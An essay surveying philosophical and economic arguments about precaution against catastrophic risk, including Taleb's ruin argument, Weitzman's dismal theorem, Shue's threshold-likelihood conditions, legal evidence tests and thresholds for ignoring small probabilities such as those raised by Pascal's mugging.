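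The philosopher Giovanni Tagliabue objects to treating "GMOs" as a category in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Nassim Taleb’s Precautionary Principle nonsense and warped “GMO” pseudo-category* (2015). Breeders have produced potatoes that lack a certain type of starch both by genetic engineering and by mutating the plant with chemicals or radiation. Taleb's rule would restrict the engineered potato and allow the mutated one, though they share the trait. Traditional methods also produced the Lenape potato, which turned out to be highly toxic. Tagliabue would test every new variety, whatever method produced it.

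The safety record of genetically modified crops doesn't settle whether they carry a small risk of ruin. The National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) found no substantiated evidence that the modified crops on sale posed different risks to human health from conventional ones, though the committee acknowledged that subtle or long-term effects are hard to detect. Taleb and colleagues would reply that surviving one round of Russian roulette does not make the game safe. They would be partly right, because a technology with a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing ruin each year would still have an 82 per cent chance of causing none in twenty years.

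But the scientists' main point was that there is no known route to catastrophe, and the shortness of the record doesn't answer that. Taleb and colleagues hold that analysts can tell whether a harm could spread worldwide without knowing what the harm would be. In effect, they require only the part of a mechanism that explains how harm spreads. The philosopher Henry Shue requires a complete mechanism that is well understood and whose conditions are already accumulating. For modified crops, Taleb and colleagues show that genes and farming practices can spread widely, but not that anything fatal to humanity would spread with them. The ruin argument explains why people should avoid activities that can end in ruin, but it can't establish that growing modified maize is one of them.

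### Maximin and Sunstein's principle

The simplest rule for avoiding disaster is maximin, the worst-case rule that Bostrom distinguished from his own maxipok. The economist John Harsanyi showed its flaw with a well-known example. A New Yorker can take a dull, badly paid job at home or a much better one in Chicago, but she must fly there, and the plane might crash. The worst outcome of going is death, so under maximin she should stay, however safe the flight and however good the job. Maximin considers only the worst outcome of each option and ignores how likely that outcome is.

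Official versions of the precautionary principle are usually milder. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. *Gain-of-Function Research* describes this as a relatively weak version of the principle. It leaves regulators free to weigh costs and commits them to little.

Sunstein tried to find a rule between these two. He set out his Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, in progressively stronger versions, in an article of that name and in the book *Worst-Case Scenarios* (both 2007). Under the most modest version, regulators should take the expected value of a catastrophe seriously even when it is very unlikely. A one-in-100,000 chance of 200 million deaths has an expected toll of 2,000 deaths, so a regulator who would act to prevent 2,000 certain deaths should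 not ignore it.

A stronger version of the argument also counts the harm that would follow the first deaths, since killing 200 million people at once could wreck governments and economies. A still stronger version adds a margin of safety. A society might pay more than the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe, as householders do when they insure against fire. How large a margin is worth buying depends on its price and on what else the money could do.

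Only the most ambitious version resembles maximin. It applies when regulators cannot assign any probabilities to the outcomes, which economists call uncertainty. Regulators may then reasonably try to eliminate the worst case, provided that doing so does not cost too much. Sunstein (2002) had already conceded in *Probability Neglect* that people who cannot assign probabilities might do well to follow maximin.

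So Sunstein, unlike a follower of maximin, uses probabilities wherever he can get them and always considers what a precaution would sacrifice. Most of his principle corrects or extends an expected-value calculation, and the margin of safety adds a finite aversion to risk. A big enough benefit could therefore persuade him to accept a small risk of ruin that Taleb would still refuse.

### The dismal theorem

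Weitzman reached an alarming conclusion about climate change while still using expected-value reasoning. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he asked how much consumption people should give up today to guarantee people in a warmer world a little more. Economists assume, as Cramer did, that extra wealth matters more to someone who has less. In one common version of this assumption, halving a person's consumption makes an extra unit worth four times as much to her.

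Suppose that climate damage might halve the world's consumption, or halve it twice, or three times, and that each further halving is half as likely as the one before. Each step then counts for four times as much at half the probability. With starting odds chosen to keep the sums easy, the expected value of one more unit is

½ × 4 + ¼ × 16 + ⅛ × 64 + … = 2 + 4 + 8 + …,

which grows without limit. Starting from much smaller odds would not help, because the terms would still double. This is a relative of the St Petersburg game, with ever deeper poverty in place of ever larger prizes. If the probabilities of worse outcomes fell as fast as they do in the tails of a bell curve, the sum would settle on a finite number.

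Weitzman argued that we are not justified in assuming that the possible outcomes of climate change follow a bell curve. Scientists have to estimate the spread of outcomes from limited data, and uncertainty about the spread produces a distribution with fat tails, in which extreme outcomes have a substantial share of the probability. He very roughly estimated a 5 per cent chance that warming would eventually exceed 10°C and a 1 per cent chance that it would exceed 20°C.

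Weitzman did not conclude that society should spend everything it has on the climate. Capping the size of the worst possible loss makes the expected loss finite, but the result then depends heavily on the cap, and nobody knows where to set it. The dismal theorem therefore undermines confidence in the precise figures of ordinary cost-benefit analysis more than it supports refusing to multiply probabilities by stakes.

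William Nordhaus, an economist whose own model had favoured a gradual climate policy, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He agreed that the choice of distribution matters greatly, but showed that the infinite result requires special conditions: the tails must be fat enough, and the value of extra consumption must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would pay almost any price to remove an infinitesimal chance of losing everything, for instance to an asteroid, and Nordhaus thought real societies plainly do not have them. His reply works well against the infinite result, but less well against Weitzman's more modest point that the calculation is very sensitive to outcomes about which we know little.

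Estimates of extreme warming have mostly come down since then. The usual measure is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a likely range of 2 to 4.5°C and said it could not exclude much higher values. Its 2021 report narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C and gave 2 to 5°C as very likely, meaning a probability of at least 90 per cent. Some scientists still argue for a higher sensitivity, including James Hansen and colleagues, who estimated about 4.8°C in 2023.

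This newer evidence makes Weitzman's odds for 10 and 20°C look too high. It does not directly refute them, because they included slow feedbacks, such as the release of methane, that the standard measure leaves out, and a narrower range does not prove that the tail is thin. But anyone who used his odds to argue for emergency measures would have to revise the argument, while someone who simply refused to risk ruin would not have to, as long as any chance of it remained.

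### Price's low bar

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, offers a more workable principle: the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that had dismissed talk of existential risk from artificial intelligence as fearmongering, and he thought the editors had overlooked this basic safety rule.

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had caused the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets, to fail. Six months earlier, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, which supplied the rockets, had warned managers of a catastrophe. The day before the launch, with temperatures below freezing forecast, he and four colleagues argued for hours that it was too dangerous. Thiokol at first recommended a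 delay. One NASA official said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, another asked whether he should wait until April, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers.

NASA's management claimed to aim for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000 for the space shuttle. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission of inquiry, found that engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Price suggests that a technology that could end the species should be far safer than the shuttle. He takes commercial aviation's record, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

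Price's threshold for taking a risk seriously falls as the stakes rise, as it would under expected-value reasoning, though he does not apply that reasoning strictly. If the acceptable risk fell in exact proportion to the number of deaths, NASA's target for a crew of seven would become about one in 100 trillion for eight billion people. Taking a risk seriously may also only mean investigating it, whereas Taleb's rule forbids the risky action.

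The *Challenger* case is also poor evidence for attending to tiny probabilities. One in 100 is not tiny, and Boisjoly could explain why the cold made a particular part dangerous. A manager who ignored every risk below one in a million, or every risk without a known cause, should still have stopped the launch. Price concedes that Pascal's mugging is a reasonable worry for his principle, since a severe enough potential catastrophe could reduce the probability needed to take it seriously to almost zero. He answers that we have to rely partly on the judgement of the experts raising the alarm, and that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

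### When every option carries a risk of ruin

Sunstein's best-known objection to strong precaution, developed in *Laws of Fear* (2005), is that it forbids both acting and not acting, because both carry risks. Taleb and colleagues avoid the everyday form of this objection by limiting their rule to ruin, since neither crossing a road nor staying at home endangers the species. The objection is harder to answer when both acting and not acting could lead to ruin.

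People risk ruin whether or not they build a defence against asteroids. A system for deflecting them would lower the chance that an impact destroys civilisation, but the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that someone could misuse the same technology to steer an asteroid towards the Earth. Taleb and colleagues generally prefer to remove the source of a danger, since new interventions have unforeseen effects. That is sensible advice about many man-made dangers, but nobody can remove the source of asteroids. The philosopher Neil Manson extends the problem by inventing catastrophes that a precaution might cause.

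The natural way to repair the rule is to choose whichever option has the lowest total probability of ruin. But this requires the probability estimates that the rule was supposed to avoid. And if avoiding ruin always comes first, a society would have to accept even centuries of poverty to lower its risk by one part in a trillion.

The rule would be less demanding if it prohibited only acts whose chance of causing ruin is above a threshold, such as one in 10 million, and treated the rest normally. But by Taleb's own formula, ten million independent acts, each exactly at the threshold, carry a combined 63 per cent chance of ruin. The limit would therefore have to apply to the total risk from everything a society does over a long period, and someone would have to divide the permitted risk between medicine, energy, weapons research and the rest. It is hard to see how to do that without comparing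 benefits and probabilities. The rule could still cap the total risk, which would stop the repeated use of the doubling machine, but within the cap people would have to weigh benefits and probabilities as usual.

### Vivid outcomes and neglected probabilities

People who think hard about a terrible outcome may stop considering how likely it is. Sunstein calls this probability neglect. His clearest evidence comes from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, in which Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked participants how much they would pay to avoid a hypothetical experiment with a 1, 99 or 100 per cent chance of a bad outcome. For some participants the outcome was a $20 penalty, and for others it was a short, painful but harmless electric shock.

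| Bad outcome | Median payment to avoid a 1% chance | Median payment to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

As the chance rose from 1 to 99 per cent, the amount people would pay to avoid losing money rose eighteenfold, while the amount they would pay to avoid the shock less than doubled. On these figures, people would pay more than half as much to avoid a shock that would almost certainly never come as to avoid one that was nearly certain.

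Sunstein ran a similar test on 83 law students, asking what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When he described the cancer plainly, raising the risk from one in a million to one in 100,000 increased the average payment from $71 to $194. When he described it as gruesome and intensely painful, the average rose from $133 to $241, a smaller proportional increase. Sunstein acknowledged that the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. In both groups, the average payment less than tripled when the risk rose tenfold.

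There is reason to be cautious about the shock result, because another experiment in the same 2001 paper did not replicate. It offered 40 people a choice between a kiss from a favourite film star and $50. When the prize was certain, 35 per cent chose the kiss, and when there was only a 1 per cent chance of receiving it, 70 per cent did. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated this experiment with 7,218 people and found a slight difference in the opposite direction, with 51 per cent choosing the kiss when the prize was certain and 47 per cent when the chance was 1 per cent. It did not repeat the shock experiment. There is more evidence for the broader finding that people respond weakly to differences between small probabilities. In one insurance study that Sunstein describes, people were willing to pay the same average premium to insure against risks of one in 100,000, one in a million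 and one in 10 million.

Taleb and colleagues dismiss this kind of research on the grounds that experimenters consider probabilities but leave out consequences, which may be much worse in real life than standard models assume. That is a fair warning about asking people to insure against ill-defined disasters, but it does not explain the shock experiment, where the shock was the same whether its probability was 1 or 99 per cent.

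Neglecting probability does not always make people too cautious. Sunstein finds that people treat a small enough risk as zero, as Wilkinson also describes, but pay well over the expected loss for insurance once a risk has caught their attention. They may therefore spend too little on a danger nobody can picture and too much on a vivid one of the same size. Someone who refuses on principle to risk ruin need not be making either mistake, since she may know the probability and still refuse. The danger is that a frightening description can lead people to call a risk ruinous even though it makes the risk no more likely.

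## The case for asking first whether there is a known mechanism

A frightening description of a harm does not explain how it could happen. Henry Shue, a political philosopher at Oxford who writes about climate change, thinks people facing a possible disaster should look for that explanation before they worry about a precise probability. Like Taleb, he holds that a society should sometimes act to prevent a terrible loss even when nobody can calculate its probability. But he also wants a way to separate such dangers from everything else an anxious person can imagine.

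### Shue's three conditions

Shue, in *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action* (2015), argues that a society must act promptly and vigorously when three conditions hold together:

- Massive loss: the possible losses are enormous.
- Threshold likelihood: the losses are significantly likely, even if nobody can put a figure on them, because scientists understand the mechanism well and the conditions for its working are accumulating.
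- Non-excessive costs: prevention does not cost too much.

Whether a cost is excessive depends on the loss it would prevent. In *Deadly Delays, Saving Opportunities*, the earlier essay in which he proposed the conditions, Shue allows that a price too high for preventing one extra hurricane a year might be reasonable for saving scores of major cities from the sea. He adds that the cost of cutting emissions would be excessive if it used up funds that would otherwise keep millions of people from starving, though he thinks a society can afford to do both.

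Once the conditions hold, Shue would "ignore entirely questions of probability beyond a certain minimal level of likelihood". He thinks society should push the likelihood of the disaster as close to zero as it can, and may stop when further reductions become inordinately expensive or when compelling evidence shows that the probability is low after all.

Shue's position is closer to refusing to risk ruin than to expected-value reasoning, since he never multiplies a loss by a probability. Unlike Taleb, he lets the cost of a precaution count against it even when the loss would be catastrophic. He also defers to a good probability estimate when there is one, because threshold likelihood is a substitute for a probability that nobody can calculate.

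Shue calls threshold likelihood the "anti-paranoia requirement". It would be a disaster if all the oxygen on Earth burst into flame, but nobody has a reason to take precautions against this, because there is no known mechanism by which it could happen. The requirement is partly theoretical, since the mechanism must be understood, and partly observational, since there must be evidence that the conditions for it are coming together. Both parts are needed because someone with only the theory might worry about every process that could ever cause a disaster, even if nothing had set it in motion, while someone with only the observations might mistake any alarming trend for the start of a catastrophe.

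### Why an unknown probability may be large

A danger may be probable even if nobody can calculate its probability. Someone drawing a ball from a bag whose contents she knows nothing about cannot give the chance of drawing a black one, and for all she knows every ball in the bag is black. Yet people often assume that a danger with an unknown probability must be improbable. Shue suggests that they are treating the probability like a distant object that is too small to see.

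This removes a bad reason for complacency but gives no reason for alarm, because for all she knows the bag contains no black balls. A reason for alarm has to come from the mechanism, and the mechanism does not always provide one. A woman who buys a lottery ticket every week understands how people win and keeps accumulating tickets, but her chance of winning remains minute.

Shue can reply that the person in the example knows the odds, and so has the compelling evidence that would override his test. The example still shows that an understood mechanism and accumulating conditions do not guarantee a significant likelihood. They make it reasonable to suspect a significant likelihood when there is no better evidence, which is a weaker claim than Shue's.

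### The West Antarctic ice sheet

Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on rock below sea level. Warm ocean water melts the ice near the grounding line, where it leaves the rock and begins to float. In many places the rock slopes down inland, so as the line retreats it reaches thicker ice, which flows into the sea faster. The glaciologist John Mercer warned in 1978 that the loss of this ice would probably be the first disastrous result of continuing to burn fossil fuels.

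When Shue first proposed his conditions, he did not think the most extreme climate events met them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had said in 2007 that the ice sheet was not considered likely to collapse in the twenty-first century, and he wanted to avoid alarmism. Then two studies in 2014 reported that glaciers in the region were retreating rapidly. Shue concluded that the collapse had become irreversible and would probably take another 200 to 300 years. One study observed that the ice had been out of balance since before 1996, and perhaps for decades before that.

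He concluded that the last chance to prevent a disaster can pass long before the disaster begins, so people who wait for certainty may wait until it is too late to act. He thought acting too early was a milder mistake. If the present generation cuts emissions and it turns out there was more time, it will have done more for its descendants than it owed them, at a cost it could bear.

Shue was more confident than his evidence allowed. The title of one of the 2014 studies describes the collapse as only "potentially under way", and glaciologists still disagree about whether the retreat has become irreversible. But if he was right about the ice, his own test had failed to give a warning, because the collapse was already in progress when he judged that the conditions for such events were not yet accumulating. The mistake made little difference to his advice, since he already wanted to cut emissions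 for other reasons. It would matter more for a danger that needed a separate remedy.

He applied the test to other processes, including the melting of the Greenland and East Antarctic ice sheets, which hold enough water to raise the sea by about 7 and 50 metres respectively. All of these processes have happened before. Scientists understand in general how they work but do not know every combination of conditions that could start each one, so they cannot say when it might happen or how likely it is.

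Shue answers by looking for a condition that every route to the disaster has in common. He imagines a man who might punch him. The man's mood and whether his girlfriend is listening may both matter, but he only punches people who have remarked on his weight. Shue can stay safe by avoiding that remark, without understanding anything else about the man's temper. He argues that rising carbon dioxide is likewise a necessary condition for all the climate disasters on his list, with support from observation, theory, computer models and the geological record. A society that stops the rise can therefore prevent disasters whose other causes it does not fully understand.

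### When the conditions do not hold

Shue claims that his conditions are jointly sufficient for a duty to act, which implies nothing about what a society should do when one of them is not met. A very high fever is a sufficient reason to call a doctor, but a patient with chest pains and a normal temperature should call one too. Anyone who says that a danger without a known mechanism gives no reason to act is treating a known mechanism as necessary, and needs a separate argument for that.

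The weakest form of this claim is that the lack of a known mechanism is evidence of a low probability. Someone who maximises expected value can agree and will still hand over their wallet to Pascal's mugger if the promised reward is large enough. To prevent this, the rule must exclude dangers without a known mechanism from the expected value calculation, whatever the stakes.

One practical argument for the stronger form is that people can reduce a risk only if they have some idea which of their actions increase it. A government that wants to protect the ice knows that it should cut carbon emissions, because carbon dioxide is part of the mechanism that melts the ice. If it wanted to stop the world's oxygen from catching fire, it would have no idea where to begin, and it could spend a fortune without any reason to think it had made the fire less likely.

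The philosopher Catriona McKinnon raises a related worry about deciding how much protection is adequate. If we know only that a catastrophe's probability lies somewhere between zero and one, she writes, "we must rely on guesswork". Shue thinks that knowing the mechanisms gives us a basis for such decisions.

These are good reasons to want a mechanism before paying for a specific precaution. They are weaker reasons to ignore a danger altogether, because a society that doesn't know the cause can still study the threat, or store food and medicine that would help in many kinds of disaster.

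### Nordmann's ranking of possibilities

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who studies how people assess new technologies, offers a more ambitious defence of requiring a known mechanism first. In *(Im)Plausibility2*, he orders claims from the merely thinkable to the real.

A circle with corners is logically impossible. A perpetual-motion machine is logically possible but would break the laws of nature. Nordmann counts time travel and a mountain of gold the size of Manhattan as physically possible, though no one on this planet could bring them about. An economy run on hydrogen is technically possible but not feasible as long as producing the hydrogen takes more energy than it yields. Horse-drawn buses are feasible, since cities used to run them, but it is not plausible that cities will go back to them.

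Nordmann defines a plausible scenario as a feasible one that people can imagine fairly easily in the world as it is, and that would not greatly surprise them if it happened. In his ranking, people ask how likely a scenario is only after they have decided that it is a serious possibility.

This order matters because expected-value reasoning lets a large loss make up for a low probability, while Nordmann denies that it can make up for implausibility. His example is the fear that a particle collider might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. However terrible that would be, he says, the idea "remains simply implausible". On this view, Pascal's mistake was agreeing to name a probability for the mugger's magical powers.

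Nordmann also warns about scenarios that seem plausible only because they assume an invented future. If the police could read minds, for example, it would be plausible for them to arrest people before they committed crimes. But nothing in the present world leads to mind-reading, and a listener who concentrates on the arrests may forget to question that assumption. He recommends restating such claims as claims about trends already under way, and he suspects that many, perhaps all, would not hold up when restated. He also thinks that anyone who takes a scenario seriously should have to defend its plausibility.

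The warning about invented futures is useful even if one rejects the ranking. A weakness of the ranking is that plausibility depends partly on what people find easy to imagine, and Sunstein's evidence about vivid outcomes suggests that ease of imagination is a poor guide to danger. Nordmann concedes that the real world includes much that had seemed implausible, so his filter will sometimes exclude things that go on to happen. He does not show that people should ignore the stakes when deciding how often to risk that mistake. Physicists examined the collider scenario in formal safety reviews, which they would probably not have done if the possible loss had been minor.

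### Betz on real possibility

In *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* (2016), the philosopher Gregor Betz distinguishes a real possibility, which depends on how the world is, from an epistemic possibility, which is consistent with what people currently know. He argues that nobody can directly determine what is really possible, though one might ask this to avoid relying on imagination.

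Someone who says a harm is really possible is claiming that it is consistent with present knowledge and that present knowledge about it is complete. Someone who denies this is claiming that the harm conflicts with present knowledge and that this knowledge is correct. Both claims depend on a judgement about how good present knowledge is, and that judgement may be wrong.

Betz calls a possibility verified when someone has shown that it is consistent with background knowledge, and falsified when someone has shown that it conflicts with that knowledge. Verifying a possibility is much less than showing that it will happen. His example of a scenario that scientists may be able to rule out is the most extreme forms of runaway greenhouse warming, for which he cites James Hansen and colleagues.

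Many imagined harms have been neither shown to be possible nor ruled out. They contain no known contradiction, but nobody has shown that they fit with everything else scientists know. Working out a mechanism is one way to show this, since each link has to be consistent with the relevant science, so a mechanism makes a feared harm much more credible. The lack of one does not refute the harm, because ruling it out would take a positive argument that it cannot happen.

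Betz's distinctions support treating a harm with a known mechanism differently from a harm without one, but not treating the second as impossible. He thinks policymakers should expect to be surprised, because their list of possible outcomes may be badly wrong. He also repeats a warning from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who has proposed his own tests for arguments from mere possibility. Hansson observes that, under deep uncertainty, where people draw the line between the possible and the impossible can influence a decision as much as the rule they use to choose between options.

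### Steel's consistency test

The philosopher of science Daniel Steel comes closest to showing that precaution needs something like a mechanism, though that is not his aim. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem 2017) quotes one of the rules he considers, which says that society should phase out or significantly restrict an activity if there is a "scientifically plausible mechanism" by which it can lead to catastrophe. Under this rule, the mechanism must be plausible, but scientists need not have proved it.

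This rule, like Shue's, gives a sufficient condition. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), describes the precautionary principle as a template with three blanks: how bad the harm has to be, how much people have to know about its causes, and what precaution to take. The required knowledge can range from a bare possibility to solid scientific evidence.

Steel requires a precaution to be consistent, which means that the rule used to justify it must not also prohibit it. Suppose a government bans any activity that might possibly cause a catastrophe, and therefore bans coal. The ban itself might possibly cause a catastrophe, perhaps by starting a chain of economic collapse and war, so the rule forbids the ban as well. The rule would forbid almost any precaution in the same way, since critics can invent a catastrophe that the precaution might cause, as Neil Manson does.

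Now suppose the government requires a scientifically plausible mechanism. There is one for climate catastrophe. Steel sees little basis for the claim that a carbon tax would cause an economic catastrophe, since estimates put its cost at 1 to 3.5 per cent of world output by 2050. The rule therefore supports the tax.

Requiring a known mechanism answers Sunstein's complaint that strong precaution forbids both acting and not acting, at least when only one side has a mechanism. This is also the best argument for having some such requirement, because a rule that bare possibilities can trigger gives no usable advice. But Steel points out that a fixed standard of evidence does not always remove the conflict. The original danger and the danger created by the precaution may both meet the standard, as when a system for deflecting asteroids could also be used to aim them.

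A government needs some evidence that favours one story over its rivals, but the argument does not show that this evidence must be a mechanism. If thousands of patients fell ill after taking a new drug, and similar patients who had not taken it stayed well, doctors could stop prescribing it before anyone knew how it did the damage. Boyer-Kassem reports Stirling and Gee's view that the precautionary principle matters most when people cannot even list the possible outcomes, and some harms have been discovered before their mechanisms. But there can be no record of past human extinctions to consult, so someone who fears a new way for extinction to happen will have to rely mainly on mechanisms, or on evidence about their separate parts.

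Manson makes a different objection in his review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. Steel calls the effects of climate change catastrophic but not the cost of a carbon tax. He never says exactly what makes something a catastrophe, or how to compare a catastrophe for health with one for the economy. Without those standards, a person could change whether a precaution passes by describing the losses differently.

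### Two legal tests

Courts and regulators have had to decide how much evidence of a feared harm is enough to justify action. In 1998 the Council of the European Union banned several antibiotics, including Pfizer's virginiamycin, that farmers added to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. The Council feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to the drug and pass that resistance to bacteria in people, and that related medicines would then stop working. One of the EU's scientific committees had advised that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had already banned it. Pfizer challenged the Council's ban.

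According to Segnana's *Precautionary Principle* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance did not demand conclusive evidence that the risk was real in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). But it held that regulators could not rely on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". They could act only if the risk was adequately supported by the scientific data available at the time. The ban Pfizer challenged met this standard, and the court rejected all of the company's claims, according to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP, 2002).

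The word "only" makes scientific support a necessary condition for precaution, which Shue's argument did not do. The court said the purpose of a risk assessment is to judge both how probable the harm is and how serious it would be, and it did not insist on a complete mechanism. The judgment therefore supports refusing to act on conjecture, but it gives little support for replacing probabilities with mechanisms.

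The United States adopted a similar test for a different purpose. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. From 1978, the White House's Council on Environmental Quality required agencies to analyse the worst case when important information was missing. Critics complained that this invited endless speculation, because one can always think of something worse.

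In 1986 the Council replaced this requirement with a new version of the rule, 40 CFR 1502.22. Agencies still had to consider catastrophic effects with a low probability, but only if the analysis was supported by credible scientific evidence and did not rest on "pure conjecture". The Supreme Court accepted the change in 1989. The Council moved the rule to another section in 2020. In 2025 it withdrew all its regulations under the Act, so the rule no longer binds federal agencies, although the Act remains in force.

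The European test determined when regulators could restrict a product, whereas the American test determined when officials had to examine a danger and describe it to the public. Both tests excluded conjecture, even though examining a danger is far less burdensome than banning a product and might seem to warrant a lower standard. The reason seems to have been that even attention is too scarce to give to every catastrophe that someone can describe.

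### From bare possibility to observed precursor

Sorting dangers only by whether they have a mechanism is too crude for these cases. The scale below combines Nordmann's ranking with Shue's conditions, and each grade requires more evidence than the one above it in the table.

| Grade | What people know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bare possibility | The harm involves no contradiction | A mugger uses magical powers to kill 3^^^^3 people |
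| Physical possibility | It breaks no known law of nature, but there is no evidence of a process leading to it | Visitors from another star destroy humanity |
| Partial mechanism | Evidence supports some links, but at least one link to the catastrophe is missing | Genetically modified crops cause a worldwide famine |
| Complete mechanism | Evidence supports every link, but nobody has seen the conditions accumulate | A large asteroid hits the Earth and harvests fail |
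| Threshold likelihood | Scientists understand the mechanism, and the conditions are accumulating | Much of the East Antarctic ice sheet melts |
| Observed precursor | An early stage of the process is already visible | The West Antarctic ice sheet collapses after its glaciers begin to retreat |

A danger should be graded by the weakest step in the explanation of how it would cause extinction. Scientists can observe the climate warming, but someone who claims that warming will kill everyone also has to explain how the last survivors would die. Without that explanation, the claim about extinction has only a partial mechanism, however good the evidence for the warming. Both examples at the bottom of the table are disasters that would unfold over centuries, and neither would by itself cause human extinction.

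The grades measure the kind of evidence people have, and a danger with better evidence is not always more probable. Following Steel's idea of proportionality, a government might pay for research into a danger with a partial mechanism and save expensive restrictions for dangers that have reached threshold likelihood.

Asteroids show why even that can't be a strict rule. Astronomers know of no large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in the coming century, and the conditions for an impact are not building up the way carbon dioxide is, so an impact does not meet Shue's definition of threshold likelihood. But craters and telescope surveys give scientists a reasonable idea of how often large asteroids strike, which is reason enough to keep looking for them.

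## The case for ignoring small probabilities or limiting value

Some decision theorists would ignore any risk whose probability falls below a cut-off, whether or not anyone knows what might cause it. For example, they would compare astronomers' estimate of how often large asteroids strike with the cut-off, and ignore the risk if the estimate was lower. Others limit how good or bad an outcome can be, or replace expected value with a less demanding test. Any of these rules would let Pascal refuse to give the mugger his wallet without disputing the mugger's arithmetic, but he would have to accept some odd conclusions about other choices.

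### Choosing a threshold

Nicolaus Bernoulli's own answer to the St Petersburg game, in 1714, was that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. Later writers proposed specific thresholds. The naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, because a healthy man of 56 has about that chance of dying within a day and does not worry about it. The mathematician Condorcet proposed one in 144,768. Émile Borel, another mathematician, thought one in a million negligible in an individual's life, and used one in 10^15 for the Earth as a whole. The philosopher Bradley Monton, who revived the idea in 2019 and named it Nicolausian discounting, set his threshold at about one in 2 × 10^15.

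To use a threshold, a person crosses out every outcome whose probability is below it, scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and calculates expected value as usual. In the St Petersburg game, each toss adds a dollar to the expected value until the tosses become too improbable to count:

| Threshold | Last toss that counts | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | 13th | about $13 |
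| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | 17th | about $17 |
| Borel, 1 in a million | 19th | about $19 |
| Monton, 1 in 2 quadrillion | 50th | about $50 |

Monton's threshold is 200 billion times smaller than Buffon's, yet it raises the value of the game less than fourfold. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) repeats a case of Monton's in which someone with 1,000 days to live can stake 999 of them on a version of the game that pays in days of life and stops after 999 tosses. The expected payoff is 999 days, so the bet is fair, and a small bonus would make it favourable. But seven times out of eight, it would leave the player with fewer than ten days. Under Monton's threshold, only the first 50 tosses count, so the game is worth about 50 days and the player refuses.

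Monton's threshold also makes the mugger's offer worthless. Pascal gave him one chance in 10 quadrillion of keeping his promise, which is a fifth of the threshold, so a larger promise would not make the offer worth anything. But if Pascal had put the chance ten times as high, at one in a quadrillion, it would have been above the threshold, and he would have valued the offer of 1,000 quadrillion happy days at 1,000 days.

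A common defence of expected value is that people who follow it will almost certainly come out ahead over a long series of gambles. One argument for a threshold is that nobody lives long enough for this defence to apply to gambles at Monton's odds. Someone who took one every second for a century would have about one chance in 630,000 of ever winning. But if everyone on Earth did the same, there would be more than 12,000 wins. A threshold that suits one person's lifetime may therefore be too high for a government or for humanity, as Borel's two figures suggest.

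### Thresholds in American regulation

Regulators work with far higher thresholds than Monton's. Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, a survey by a law professor, gives these examples from the United States:

| Regulator or rule | Risk | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency | Lifetime cancer risk from an inactive waste site | 1 in a million |
| Food and Drug Administration | Lifetime cancer risk from some food additives, for a heavy consumer | 1 in a million |
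| Occupational Safety and Health Administration | Cancer risk from exposure over a whole working life | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Yearly risk of prompt death in a reactor accident, for people living nearby | 1 in 2 million |
| National Flood Insurance Program | A flood of a given height in any one year | 1 in 100 |

The cut-offs differ partly because they apply to different kinds of risk. Several apply to one person's risk, regardless of how many people share it. If each of 300 million people faced a one-in-a-million risk of cancer, about 300 would get it. The flood rule applies to a single year, but a flood with a one-in-100 chance each year has a 26 per cent chance of happening at least once in thirty years.

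Adler doubts that any of these thresholds has a basis in moral theory. In an expected-value calculation, a harm counts for steadily less as it becomes less probable, with no sudden drop at one in a million. An official with unlimited time and perfect judgement would therefore have no reason to use a threshold.

Officials have limited time, and infinitely many curves could relate the dose of a chemical to the harm it does, so an analyst must leave out nearly all of them. Adler accepts that this may justify some thresholds, but he finds that nobody has a good method for telling which. His argument supports ignoring far-fetched causal stories when there are too many to examine, which somewhat helps the case for requiring a known mechanism. It doesn't justify Pascal in ignoring the mugger, because Pascal has already heard the mugger's story and can easily calculate the expected value.

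### Splitting a risk until it disappears

Whether a risk falls below a threshold can depend on how finely someone divides it. In one of Barrington's examples, two military commanders have an absolute duty not to kill civilians, and each wants to test a missile that has a 0.004 chance of going astray. They ignore probabilities below 0.003. The first commander's stray missile would hit a building with 100 people inside, so he must not fire. The second commander's would hit one of two buildings, with 99 people in one and 101 in the other. Each outcome has a probability of 0.002, so he ignores both and fires.

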